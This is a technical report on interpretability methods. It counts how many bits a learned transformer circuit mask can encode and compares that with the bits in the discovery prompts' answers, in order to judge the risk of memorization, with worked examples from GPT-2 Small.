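# Counting the bits in a learned circuit mask against the data used to find it

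## Learned masks and the worry that they memorize

Neural networks learn their behaviour from data, so nobody writes down the algorithm they use. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that algorithm from a network's internals, and much of their work is finding circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that can carry out one particular behaviour while the rest is switched off.

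Researchers first found circuits by hand. Several automated methods now learn a mask instead, which is a list of N zeros and ones that specifies which parts of a trained network stay active. The network's weights stay frozen while an optimizer adjusts the mask until the active parts give the right answers on a set of example prompts, called the discovery prompts. The resulting mask may not have located the mechanism behind the behaviour, because the optimizer could have picked any of 2^N masks. A mask picked from so many can carry a good deal of information about the discovery prompts, possibly enough to store their answers. Whether it could store them depends partly on how the number of bits in the mask compares with the number needed to record the answers.

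### Circuits and ablation

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers, each with attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP block, a small ordinary network that processes each position separately. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) treats these components as nodes in a graph. Each component's input is the sum of the outputs of earlier components, so an edge runs from every component to those downstream of it, and a circuit is a subset of the edges. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (Cao, Sanh and Rush, 2021) instead masks single weights, neurons or whole weight matrices, and *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) learns masks over blocks,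 heads and neurons together. In this report, "unit" means whatever one entry of the mask switches on or off.

A standard test behaviour is indirect object identification, or IOI. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the network should continue with "Juana". An IOI circuit is a set of units that still makes "Juana" more likely than "Kristi" when all other units are off.

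Switching a unit off is called ablation, and the experimenter must choose a value to replace the unit's own. Zero ablation uses zero, as Cao and colleagues do with weights. Mean ablation uses an average. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, freeze each removed node at its mean activation over the network's training data. Counterfactual ablation uses the values the removed units take when the network runs on a second prompt, changed slightly so that a different answer is right (for IOI, one with other names). Bhaskar and colleagues prefer this because it keeps the network's internal sums within their normal range. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same kind of swap for heads and MLP blocks in two frozen Qwen3 models.

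The choice between zero and mean ablation affects the size of the circuit, and so how many bits it takes to specify it. A replication of Gao and colleagues' work, posted as *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, usually found much smaller circuits with zero ablation than with mean ablation at the same loss. For matching a pronoun to a name, the circuit had roughly 10 nodes with zero ablation and roughly 100 with mean ablation. One reply to the post reports generally finding the opposite in other experiments, so neither method can be assumed to give the smaller mask.

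### How gradient descent learns a mask

Gradient descent lowers an error score, the loss, by nudging adjustable numbers a little at a time. A switch that is either 0 or 1 cannot take a small nudge. The usual way round this is to give each unit a real-valued score, θ, and let the score control a random gate between 0 and 1. The hard-concrete gate, which Louizos, Welling and Kingma introduced in 2017, is the most common choice. In the version that Cao and colleagues use, it works as follows:

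1. Draw a random number u, uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = σ((log(u/(1−u)) + θ)/β), where σ is the sigmoid, a function that squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a temperature that sets how sharply it does so.
3. Stretch the result to 1.2s − 0.1, which runs from −0.1 to 1.1, and clip it back to the range from 0 to 1. The clipped value z is the gate.

Stretching and clipping make it possible for the gate to be exactly 0 or exactly 1. With β = 2/3 and a score of 0, the gate is exactly 0 about 17% of the time, exactly 1 about 17% of the time, and somewhere in between for the rest. A higher score makes an open gate more likely. In the counterfactual version, a partly open gate outputs z times the unit's normal value plus (1 − z) times its replacement. A small change in the score therefore makes a small change in the network's output, which gives gradient descent a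 usable gradient. Instead of using a random gate, Gao and colleagues apply a hard step to the score and replace the step's derivative with a smooth one when they compute gradients.

The loss combines a measure of fit with a sparsity penalty. The fit term can be a task loss, which is low when the masked network gives the right answer a high probability, or the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions of the full and masked networks. Minimizing the KL divergence trains the masked network to imitate the full one, including its mistakes. The sparsity penalty is needed because the optimizer could otherwise leave every gate open. Cao and colleagues penalize each unit by the probability that its gate is not zero, which is σ(θ − β log(0.1/1.1)), and multiply the average penalty by a coefficient that they raise during training. Bhaskar and colleagues instead set a target for the share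 of edges to remove and increase it step by step. Some methods add a further term. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) describes one such method, DiscoGP, which also rewards masks whose complement performs badly.

Each training step takes a batch of prompts, draws the gates, runs the masked network, computes the loss, and adjusts the scores. For GPT-2 Small, a language model with 117 million parameters, Bhaskar and colleagues run 3,000 steps with 32 prompts in each batch, so each of their 200 IOI training prompts is used about 480 times.

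At the end, every gate has to become a 0 or a 1. Haider and colleagues keep a unit when its gate is more likely to be at least partly open than fully shut, which with the constants above means a score greater than about −1.6. Bhaskar and colleagues take the average gate value as the share of units to keep and search for the threshold that gives that share. Neither method uses the scores after this step, so the bit count applies to the list of zeros and ones and not to the real-valued scores.

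Cao and colleagues depart from this outline by training a classification head on top of the frozen network together with the mask, so the mask contains only part of what their procedure learns from the data.

### What a good fit can mean

Bhaskar and colleagues say that earlier work evaluated circuits on the same examples used to find them. To avoid this, they split their data into training, validation and test prompts. They also repeated the search on GPT-2 Small from 12 random starting points. The resulting circuits were about equally faithful to the full network, but any two of them typically overlapped by only 0.5 to 0.7 (edges in both divided by edges in either). *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which one discovery method produced an IOI circuit that was as faithful as the others but contained none of the attention heads in the standard account of the task.

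Many masks fit the data, and the optimizer returns one of them. That alone does not show that anything has gone wrong. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits for the same task from prompts with common words and from prompts with rare words. The circuits differed, but in models with more than 70 million parameters, a core shared by most of them recovered at least 99% of the performance. They interpret this as evidence that discovery methods sample from a class of equally valid subgraphs.

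*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reports a less reassuring result from its replication, where a learned mask performed a nonsensical task. In the ordinary pronoun task, the network sees a clause such as "when leo ran to the beach" and has to continue with "he" or "she". The replication changed the targets to "is" for a male name and "when" for a female name. A mask of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy, while the real task needed about 10 nodes. It is hard to tell whether the 30-node mask had learned a rule about gender or a stored answer for each name, because the task has only ten names and both would fit equally well.

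A mask that succeeds on its discovery prompts may have done any of three different things.

A learned mask may isolate a mechanism that the full network uses. The clearest evidence that masks can do this comes from networks whose circuits are already known. Tracr compiles a written program into a small transformer, so its user knows which edges matter. Bhaskar and colleagues' method recovered exactly the right circuit for two such programs, one that reverses a list and one that computes the proportion of x's in a sequence.

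A learned mask may assemble a mechanism out of parts that the full network uses in some other way. This mechanism can work on new prompts and still be a false account of the network. In the replication's pronoun circuit, an attention head that normally attends to the name instead spread its attention evenly over the whole text. This did no harm because the mask had kept only channels that respond strongly to names, a shortcut the full network did not have.

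The same post gives a second example, from a simplified IOI task in which the right pronoun matches the first of two names. The two names in the discovery prompts always had opposite genders, so "match the first name" and "take the opposite of the second name" gave identical answers, and testing on fresh prompts of the same kind could not have distinguished the two rules. Of 100 runs, 77 reached the required loss, but many of those found circuits that used only the second rule and failed completely when both names had the same gender. The full network gave the right pronoun on 81% of same-gender prompts, so it cannot have been relying on that rule.

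Assembly is possible because removing units is itself a way of computing. A reply to the post points out that someone who sets many nodes in a large graph to zero or to their average values can choose nodes that matter but whose effects cancel. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) raise the same concern in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, where they split a network's weights into components. They count a component as inactive only if removing it, wholly or partly, in any combination with the other inactive components, leaves the output unchanged. Removing all of a mask's rejected units at once, in one fixed way, is a much weaker test.

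Finally, the mask may *memorize*, meaning that the choice of which units to drop stores the answers to the discovery prompts and contains no rule that carries over to new ones. Dropping a unit shifts the network's output by different amounts on different prompts. Given enough units, an optimizer can look for a combination whose shifts happen to add up to the right answer on every discovery prompt. On new prompts, the shifts would add up to the right answer only by luck, so accuracy should fall to chance.

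Testing a mask on held-out prompts can reveal memorization. Counting the mask's bits helps assess whether it had enough capacity to memorize its training data. Neither method can distinguish a mask that isolates a mechanism already in the model from one that assembles a new mechanism.

### Bits, entropy and codelength

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Someone who flips a fair coin ten times can send the results to a friend in ten binary digits, and no scheme uses fewer on average.

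Now suppose the coin lands heads 90% of the time and both people know it. A good code uses few bits for likely outcomes and more for unlikely ones. The ideal codelength for an outcome of probability p is log2(1/p) bits: 0.15 for heads and 3.32 for tails. (A sender can't send 0.15 of a binary digit, but can get very close to this rate by encoding a long run of flips together.) The average, 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, is about 0.47 bits per flip. This is the coin's entropy, the lowest average that any code can reach. A hundred flips then take about 47 bits instead of 100. The codelength also depends on the code. If the sender used a code built for a coin that lands tails 90% of the time, the same flips would take about 3 bits each on average.

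A network's predictions can serve as such a code. If the masked network gives the correct answer probability p, sending that answer takes log2(1/p) bits, and the average over prompts is the cross-entropy loss expressed in bits. Gao and colleagues prune until the loss, computed with natural logarithms, reaches 0.15. This equals about 0.22 bits per answer, compared with 1 bit for a blind guess between two answers.

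The mask has a codelength too. If sender and receiver share a numbered list of M possible masks, all equally likely, then naming one takes log2 M bits. When the mask keeps exactly k of N units, this comes to log2 C(N,k), called the mask bits. We compare the mask bits with the label bits, the number of bits needed to send the target answers before anyone has fitted a mask. A prompt with two equally likely answers adds one label bit.

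A toy example shows why mask bits should be compared with label bits. Ten two-choice prompts have 1,024 possible sets of answers, or 10 label bits. A family of 16 masks, or 4 mask bits, can produce at most 16 of those sets. If coin flips had set the answers, the chance that any mask in the family fits all ten would be at most 1 in 64, so a perfect fit is fair evidence of a real pattern. With 1,024 masks and four prompts, there are only 16 possible sets of answers, and the family may contain a mask for every one. A perfect fit is then weak evidence of a real pattern, but it does not prove memorization either, because a mask with enough bits to store the answers may still capture a rule.

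The counts that follow use two example masks. One keeps 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small. The other keeps 1,000 of 32,000 edges, close to the sparsity at which Bhaskar and colleagues compare methods on IOI. The discovery set for each mask is 200 two-choice prompts, the same size as Bhaskar and colleagues' IOI training split. Both masks therefore get the same number of label bits, but the edge mask is chosen from far more possible masks.

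## Counting the bits in a mask

The mask bits follow from the number of possible masks. Someone who has to keep exactly k of N units can pick the first in N ways, the second in N − 1 ways, and so on down to N − k + 1 ways for the last. Multiplying these numbers counts every order of picking. A mask does not record the order, and each set of k units has k! orders, so the number of different masks is

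C(N,k) = N! / (k! × (N − k)!)

If two of four heads stay on, there are 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 possible masks, and naming one takes log2 6, or about 2.6 bits. The two example masks come from far larger sets. There are about 3 × 10^28 ways to keep 26 of 144 heads, so naming one takes 94.6 bits. The number of ways to keep 1,000 of 32,000 edges has 1,931 digits, and naming one takes about 6,414 bits.

### Approximating the count

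Factorials this large overflow most calculators, but N·H(k/N) is a close approximation, where H(p) = p log2(1/p) + (1 − p) log2(1/(1 − p)) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. This is the codelength of the mask when the sender treats every entry as a separate flip of a coin that lands on "keep" with probability k/N. For the edge mask, k/N is 1/32, so each kept edge takes log2 32 = 5 bits and each dropped edge takes log2(32/31), or about 0.0458 bits. The total is 1,000 × 5 + 31,000 × 0.0458, or about 6,420 bits.

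That is slightly too many bits, because a code built on the coin also leaves room for masks with other numbers of kept edges, such as 999 or 1,001. *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions (Extended version)* (Boullé, Clérot and Hue, 2016) gives the size of the excess. With p = k/N, it is about ½ log2(2πN·p(1 − p)) bits, from Stirling's formula for large factorials. Subtracting it removes 3.5 of the head mask's 98 bits and 6.3 of the edge mask's 6,420, so the correction hardly matters for large masks.

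*No Free Prune* (Kumar, Luo and Sellke, 2024) uses the same approximation for masks over a network's weights, but its printed formula is missing a factor of N in one of its two terms. As printed, the formula gives about 5,000 bits for the edge mask instead of 6,420.

All of this assumes that both sides know k before anyone looks at the prompts, but often they don't. Bhaskar and colleagues set a target sparsity, but their runs usually end slightly short of it, and the final number of edges depends on the gate values that the optimizer reached on the prompts. The sender then has to transmit k too, which takes log2(N + 1) bits because k can be any whole number from 0 to N. Boullé and colleagues show that the two parts together have the same length as a code that averages over every possible bias of the coin with equal weight.

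| | 26 of 144 heads | 1,000 of 32,000 edges |
|---|---|---|
| N·H(k/N) | 98.1 | 6,419.9 |
| Stirling correction | −3.5 | −6.3 |
| log2 C(N,k) | 94.6 | 6,413.6 |
| Extra bits if k came from the prompts | 7.2 | 15.0 |
| One bit per unit | 144 | 32,000 |

### Sparse masks and one bit per unit

The last row of the table is the simplest code, which sends the zeros and ones unchanged. *Piggyback* (Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik, 2018) counts bits this way for learned masks that adapt a frozen image network to new tasks, and Cao and colleagues do the same when they compare the complexity of their masks with that of other probes. The code is valid and needs no agreement about k, but it uses as many bits for a mask that keeps ten units as for one that keeps half of all the units.

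How much this wastes depends on sparsity. If the mask keeps half its units, H(k/N) is 1 and there is nothing to save. A mask that keeps 72 of 144 heads takes 140 bits plus 7 for k, slightly more than the 144 bits needed to send a zero or one for each head. A mask that keeps 10% of its units takes 0.47 bits per unit, which falls to 0.08 at 1% and 0.011 at 0.1%. The head mask keeps 18% and shrinks only from 144 bits to 95, while the edge mask keeps 3% and shrinks by a factor of five. The mask for a circuit that Bhaskar and colleagues found in CodeLlama-13B, which keeps 1,041 of 3,872,820 edges, shrinks by a factor of about 280.

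The size of a very sparse mask is easier to think about in bits per kept unit, which is about log2(N/k) + 1.44. The example mask takes 6.4 bits per kept edge. Doubling the number of available edges while still keeping 1,000 would add only about one bit per kept edge, whereas keeping twice as many edges would come close to doubling the total number of bits.

Another code lists the kept units by number. *Learning with Structured Sparsity* (Huang, Zhang and Metaxas, 2009) uses this code as its baseline. It takes k log2(2N) bits, with log2 N bits to identify each unit and one more bit per unit to mark whether the list continues. For the edge mask this gives about 16,000 bits. Most of the excess over 6,414 comes from encoding the order of the list, which has no effect on the mask. There are 1,000! possible orders, so this takes about 8,500 bits. For the head mask the list takes 212 bits, more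 than one bit per head. A reader therefore needs to know which code a circuit's bit count assumes.

### The choice of unit

The choice of which units to mask can change the bit count by a factor of hundreds of thousands, while the choice of code changes it by a factor of a few. Cao and colleagues masked the language model BERT at nine grain sizes. At the coarsest, each mask entry switched one of 72 weight matrices on or off, so the mask had 72 bits at one bit per entry. A mask over neurons had 55,296 bits, and a mask over single weights had about 42 million.

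A similar spread appears within a single circuit. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) introduced DiscoGP, which learns masks over edges and weights together. Its joint IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small keeps 2.03% of the edges and 1.79% of the weights. With 32,000 edges and about 85 million weights outside the embeddings, the edge mask comes to roughly 4,600 bits and the weight mask to 11 million. Almost all of the capacity is therefore in the weights, even though the two masks keep similar percentages.

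The share of the network that a circuit keeps, such as 2%, is a poor guide to how much its mask could have stored. A mask over fine units can reproduce any mask over coarser ones and many others, and each extra mask is another chance to fit the prompts by accident.

### Tied and nested masks

The bit count of a mask depends on the number of free choices, which can be much smaller than the number of entries in the file. One method that Yu and colleagues use for comparison forces all the weights in an attention head to share one mask value. A head in GPT-2 Small has 196,608 weights, so a mask over the 144 heads would have 28 million entries if stored weight by weight. Treating those entries as independent would give about 19 million bits for a mask that keeps 26 heads. The right figure is still 95 bits, because one entry in each head determines the rest. Huang and colleagues apply the same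 idea to groups of variables in regression, where the codelength depends on the number of groups and not on how many variables each group contains.

In a nested mask, dropping a parent removes its children, whatever the values of their own entries. Haider and colleagues jointly mask blocks, heads and neurons in this way. Bhaskar and colleagues also use a nested mask, because they found that edge masks alone had trouble reaching high sparsity. They give each node its own gate and multiply each edge's gate by the gate of the node it starts from, so closing a node's gate removes all its outgoing edges.

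A nested mask should be counted from the top down, with a child adding bits only if its parent is kept. Suppose the 1,000 edges of the example mask all start from 80 of the 157 nodes that have outgoing edges, and that these 80 nodes have 16,000 outgoing edges between them. Specifying the nodes takes about 153 bits, plus 7 to give their number. Specifying 1,000 edges out of 16,000 takes about 5,390. The total is 5,550 bits, compared with 6,414 for a flat list of edges. Adding the bits for a full node mask to those for a full edge mask would overcount, because it would include entries that have no effect.

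This saves bits only if the kept edges cluster. If they start from nearly every node, the second step takes about as many bits as before, and the node mask adds more.

Stricter rules about which masks are possible can save more bits. Huang and colleagues show that if the units form a tree and a unit may stay only if its parent stays, the codelength grows with the number of kept units but not with N. They get a similar saving for connected regions of an image, where each pixel has four neighbours and about five bits per pixel are enough to grow a region outward from one point. A circuit also has to be connected, but this helps much less in a transformer, where each component feeds into every later one, so knowing that the next edge touches the circuit rules out few candidates.

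### Why the count is a ceiling

Even a correct count gives only the maximum information a mask could store. Kumar and colleagues use log2 C(N,k) as an upper bound on the mutual information between a mask and the data used to find it. The mutual information is often lower, because many different masks can make the network compute the same function.

Dead units are the clearest case. An edge affects the output only if a path of kept edges joins it to the input and another joins it to the output. The usual loss does not enforce this, so a learned mask can include dead edges, which lack at least one of these paths. Yu and colleagues search the graph after training and delete such edges, which changes no predictions. If 50 of the 1,000 edges in the example mask were dead, naming the other 950 would take about 6,164 bits, and the remaining 250 bits would describe edges that have no effect on the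 output.

Masks can also be interchangeable when there are no dead units. If two heads do the same job and the circuit needs only one of them, the optimizer may keep either. Each such choice adds a bit to the count, but that bit cannot contain information about the answers, because both options lead to the same outputs.

The overlaps of 0.5 to 0.7 between repeated runs by Bhaskar and colleagues suggest how large this effect could be. Two circuits of 1,000 edges with an overlap of 0.6 share 750 edges. Describing the second to someone who already has the first would take about 2,900 bits, nearly half the number needed to describe it from scratch, and all those bits would describe differences that barely affected faithfulness. Subtracting them from the count would be premature, though, because two circuits with the same average score can still give different answers to particular prompts, and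 any memorized answers would be among those differences.

Ideally, one would group all masks that behave alike and take the logarithm of the number of groups. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* similarly describes a statistical model's complexity as the logarithm of the number of distinguishable hypotheses it contains. By this measure, models with the same number of parameters can differ in complexity. In the tutorial's example, Stevens's and Fechner's laws both relate the physical strength of a stimulus to how strong it feels, and each has two free parameters. When researchers generated small samples from Fechner's law and fitted both laws to them, Stevens's law fitted better 67% of the time because it can match more patterns.

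Two families of masks with the same N and k can produce different numbers of distinct sets of answers. If the units being masked hardly affect the output, even a very large family can produce only a few. The ideal count would treat masks that give the same answers as one, but 2^6,414 masks are too many to group this way. In practice, log2 C(N,k) is used instead, which tends to overestimate the ideal count.

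### Priors fixed before the prompts

So far every mask with k units has counted as equally likely, but the sender and receiver can agree on a code that favors some masks over others. Huang and colleagues state the constraint on such codes, the Kraft inequality: if each mask has codelength L, the sum of 2^−L over all masks cannot exceed 1. This makes 2^−L act like a probability they assign to each mask in advance. They can shorten the codes for masks they expect, but only by lengthening others.

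Suppose earlier work on other behaviours produced a shortlist of 40 heads in GPT-2 Small that often matter. The sender first says how many of the 26 kept heads are on the shortlist, which takes log2 27, or 4.8 bits, and then identifies the kept heads on the list and those off it separately. If 24 are on it, the full description takes 4.8 + log2 C(40,24) + log2 C(104,2), or about 53 bits, which is 42 fewer than the 95 needed without the shortlist. If only 7 are on it, roughly what chance would give, the description takes about 97 bits, 2 more than without the shortlist.

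A saving of 42 bits is hard to get by luck, because at most a fraction 2^−s of all masks with 26 heads can have codes s bits shorter than 94.6 bits. The shortlist and the mask are therefore related.

The prior must not depend on the answers to the discovery prompts, a condition that rankings of units often break. In *MechRL*, Khadka (2026) trains a program to remove edges from GPT-2 Small step by step. The full graph is too large for the program to search, so for each behaviour Khadka first ranks the edges by attribution, a gradient-based estimate of how much each one affects performance, and keeps the top 3,000. Naming 1,000 of those 3,000 edges takes about 2,750 bits, but that figure should not replace 6,414 if the ranking depends on the answers to the discovery prompts.

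But the ranking comes from the behaviour's own prompts, and for most behaviours it uses the gap between the right answer and a wrong one. A receiver without the answers cannot rebuild the shortlist. Sending the shortlist would take over 14,000 bits, so it is shorter to encode the mask without it, using the full 6,414 bits. The same problem applies to a circuit made up of the top 1,000 edges in an attribution ranking. Given the ranking, 15 bits are enough to specify the cutoff, but if the ranking came from the discovery prompts, it contains most of the information the circuit gained from them.

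Khadka's search program comes closer to a genuine prior. Khadka trains it on twelve behaviours, then freezes it and applies it to seven others. Its parameters don't depend on those seven, so sender and receiver can share the program without counting its bits, as they do with the network. But at every step the program reads the attribution scores and the circuit's current faithfulness, both measured on the new behaviour's prompts, so the mask it returns still depends on those prompts. In a second experiment, Khadka trains the program for another 80 iterations on each new behaviour, which makes its parameters depend on that behaviour too, so they can no longer be left out of the count.

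The receiver could only use a prior computed without the new prompts. One could run the frozen program on the twelve training behaviours, record how often each edge is kept, and use these frequencies as probabilities. If edge i is kept with frequency q, keeping it in a new mask takes log2(1/q) bits and dropping it takes log2(1/(1 − q)). No q should be exactly 0 or 1, because then some masks would have no code. How much this prior would shorten the code depends on how many edges different behaviours share.

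### Costs that are easily missed

The mask bits cover the mask only. If someone fitted anything else to the discovery prompts, it needs bits of its own.

The largest omission from a mask's bit count is usually a trained output layer. Mallya and colleagues train a mask and a new final layer for every task. They report that a 537 MB network grows to 621 MB when five tasks are added. The extra 84 MB is exactly the size of five masks at one bit per weight, so the total excludes the new layers. The layer for their dataset of 200 bird species has about 819,000 weights. The 72-bit count for Cao and colleagues' mask also excludes a trained head. Circuits that use a language model's own output layer, as in IOI, have no new layer to count.

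Gates left at fractional values also take many bits to record. Recording a number between 0 and 1 to the nearest 1/256 takes 8 bits. If the 1,000 kept edges had fractional gates instead of fully open ones, the gate values would add 8,000 bits, more than the mask itself. At 32 bits each, a common size for storing such numbers, they would add 32,000 bits.

The experimenter also makes some choices by looking at results, such as where to set the threshold that turns scores into zeros and ones. Moving the threshold changes how many units stay, so k now depends on the prompts, and the extra log2(N + 1) bits account for that. Picking the best random seed or stopping point needs no further bits, because the chosen mask is already on the list of all possible masks. It can, however, change which prompts count as discovery prompts. Yu and colleagues save several versions of each mask during training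 and report the one with the highest accuracy on validation prompts, so those prompts count as discovery prompts too. Bhaskar and colleagues always take the final version, which avoids the problem.

Selection does add bits when the count is tighter than the full list. Suppose someone draws 16 masks at random, before seeing any prompts, and keeps the one that works best. If the receiver has the same 16 masks, identifying the chosen one takes log2 16 = 4 bits, which is all the prompts contributed. In general, picking the best of R runs adds at most log2 R bits to what a single run learned. Khadka keeps the most faithful of sixteen attempts by the search program, so a count based on what one attempt learned would need up to 4 more bits.

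The same rule applies to choices made outside the mask. Trying zero, mean and counterfactual ablation and reporting the best result adds at most 1.6 bits, and trying 1,000 combinations of settings adds at most 10. Ten bits are negligible next to 6,414 but more than a tenth of the head mask's bit count.

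## Counting the bits the discovery prompts supply

The mask bits limit how much a mask can store, and the label bits measure how much there was to store. The label bits count only the target answers, not the text of the prompts. The masked network receives each prompt as input every time it runs, so the mask has to turn the prompt into the right answer but doesn't have to reproduce the prompt itself.

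Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, set up the same count for probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a property such as part of speech from a network's activations. The sender and receiver both have the inputs, but only the sender has the labels, which it transmits in as few bits as possible. For a mask, the inputs are the discovery prompts and, with counterfactual ablation, the altered prompts that supply the replacement values.

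Storing the answers to 200 two-choice prompts takes at most 200 bits, far fewer than the 6,414 bits of the example edge mask. Counting the prompt text as well would make the mask look much too small to memorize anything. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a 16-token prompt could take up to 250 bits and 200 such prompts up to 50,000, nearly eight times the size of the mask.

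### Equal and unequal answers

If each of n prompts has K equally likely answers, the labels take n log2 K bits. For 200 prompts, that is 200 bits with two possible answers each and 400 bits with four.

The labels take fewer bits when some answers are more common than others. The total is n·H(y), where H(y) is the entropy of the answer frequencies. Suppose 180 of 200 pronoun prompts have the answer "he" and 20 have "she". Each label takes 0.47 bits on average, and the whole set takes 94. If the receiver doesn't know the frequencies, the sender also has to transmit the number of "she" prompts, as with k for a mask, which brings the total to 98.

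The right value of K depends on how the experimenter scores the mask. The original IOI study, *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), drew names from a list of 100. A receiver who knew only the list would need 6.6 bits per answer, but the receiver also has the prompt, which narrows the candidates to two, so 1 bit is enough. That is the right count for a score such as the logit difference, which compares only those two names. (A logit is the network's raw score for a token, before conversion to a probability.) If the right name must score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, K is 50,257 and a receiver guessing blindly would need 15.6 bits per answer.

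Some prompts have many correct answers. In the Greater-Than task, the network is given "The war lasted from the year 1743 to the year 17" and should favour any ending from 44 to 99. A random guess among the hundred two-digit endings is correct 56% of the time, so this prompt supplies log2(1/0.56), or 0.84 bits. A start year ending in 90 leaves only nine correct endings and supplies 3.5 bits. The average over all start years ending in 00 to 98 is about 1.4 bits.

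### The choice of baseline

The number of label bits also depends on how well the receiver can predict the labels before anyone fits a mask. If the sender and receiver agree in advance on a predictor that gives the right answer probability p, encoding the label takes log2(1/p) bits. A predictor that gives two names equal probability needs 1 bit per label. If the predictor is the full network and it gives the right name a probability of 0.95, each label takes only 0.074 bits, or about 15 bits for 200 prompts.

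The guesser is the baseline for testing whether a mask could have stored all the answers without using anything the network had learned, while the full network is the baseline for measuring how much the labels could add to the network's existing predictions. The full network already accounted for 185 of the 200 bits before the search for a mask began, so no mask can save more than 15 bits over it on these prompts.

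Masks sometimes outperform the full network. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) searched for circuits that maximized the task score. Some of their IOI circuits reached a logit difference above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full network. But a logit difference of 4.11 already gives the right name a 98% chance against the other name, which leaves only 0.02 bits per label to gain.

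The 200-bit count is a more relevant measure of how much there was to memorize than the 15-bit figure, because a mask that removes most of the network also removes most of its predictions and might restore them by storing answers. The example head mask takes 95 bits, which is more than 15 but less than 200, so a comparison is of little use unless the baseline is stated.

The number of bits the full network needs per label depends on which words the code covers. Over 100,000 IOI prompts, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. But it gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, because much of the remaining probability went to words other than the two names. A code over the whole vocabulary therefore needs an average of at least 1.03 bits per label, slightly more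 than the one bit needed to choose between two equally likely names.

| Predictor the receiver has | Bits per label | Bits for 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Even guess over 50,257 tokens | 15.6 | 3,123 |
| Even guess over 100 names | 6.6 | 1,329 |
| Even guess between two names | 1 | 200 |
| GPT-2 Small, any token allowed | at least 1.03 | at least 206 |
| GPT-2 Small, two names only | at least 0.04 | at least 8 |

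The last two rows are lower limits because they use averages over prompts, and a few badly predicted labels raise the true bit count. The count also depends on the prompts, not only on the scoring. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts GPT-2 Small's accuracy on the paper's own IOI prompts at 79.7%. If the receiver knows only how often the network picks the right one of two names, correcting the network's mistakes on 200 prompts would take about 12 bits at 99.3% accuracy and 146 bits at 79.7%. Anyone who uses this baseline should measure it on the discovery prompts, with the same score they use for the mask.

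Another possible baseline is the fully ablated network, with every maskable unit switched off. Comparing the circuit with this baseline measures how much of the fit comes from the units that the mask keeps. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use it in their faithfulness score, (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅)), where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, G the full network and ∅ the fully ablated one. A circuit scores 0 if it matches the ablated network and 1 if it matches the full one. The equivalent in bits is the number of bits needed to encode the labels with every maskable unit off, minus the number needed with the mask applied.

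The ablated network's predictions depend on the replacement values. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, argue that the ablation partly determines the task. Mean ablation removes what varies across prompts and preserves what is constant, including the fact that the next word should be a name. Zero ablation removes the constant information too, so the circuit has to supply it. Miller et al. show the effect in the Tracr network that computes the proportion of x's, where one edge matters only because it carries token positions. The circuit needs this edge under zero ablation, but not when the replacement values come from another prompt, because the positions are the same in both prompts.

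When IOI is scored over the whole vocabulary, the number of bits per label could depend heavily on the ablation method. If mean ablation left the network spreading its probability evenly over 100 names, each label would take 6.6 bits to encode. If zero ablation left the probability spread evenly over the whole vocabulary, each label would take about 15.6 bits. If only two names were scored, each label would take about 1 bit under either method.

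Counterfactual ablation can make the baseline worse than guessing. If the mask covers every path from the prompt to the output, the fully ablated network gives the same answer as the full network gives to the altered prompt. Suppose that answer is the other name, with probability 0.95. The right name then has probability 0.05, which gives a log loss of 4.3 bits per prompt, or 864 bits over 200 prompts. But 200 two-way answers contain at most 200 bits, so the count of what a mask could memorize should stop at 200. The excess arises because the baseline puts most of its probability on the wrong name.

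### Matching the full network's output

So far the target has been a single right answer. Bhaskar and colleagues, Haider and colleagues, and Conmy and colleagues instead minimize the KL divergence from the full network's predictions. Each prompt then gives a target probability for every token in the vocabulary, which is much more to memorize than one label.

The count would be infinite if the mask had to match the full network's probabilities exactly, because a probability can have any number of decimal places. In practice no sparse mask matches exactly, so the count has to be for a match within some tolerance, and that tolerance has to appear next to the result.

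In the two-name case, the target is now one number, the probability of the first name. The sender picks the closest value from a grid that both sides share. To keep the KL divergence below about 0.01 (in natural logarithms), the grid needs around 11 values, spaced more closely near 0 and 1. That takes 3.5 bits per prompt, or about 700 for 200 prompts. At a tolerance of 0.08, four values are enough, which takes 2 bits per prompt. At 0.4, two values are enough, which takes 1 bit per prompt, the same as a plain label. The divergence grows with the square of the error, so making the tolerance four times tighter adds about one bit for each number.

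A sensible tolerance is the divergence the finished mask reached, since a mask can't have stored detail it failed to reproduce. Hand-found circuits give an idea of the range. Conmy and colleagues measured a divergence from the full network of 0.078 for the Greater-Than circuit and 0.44 for the IOI circuit.

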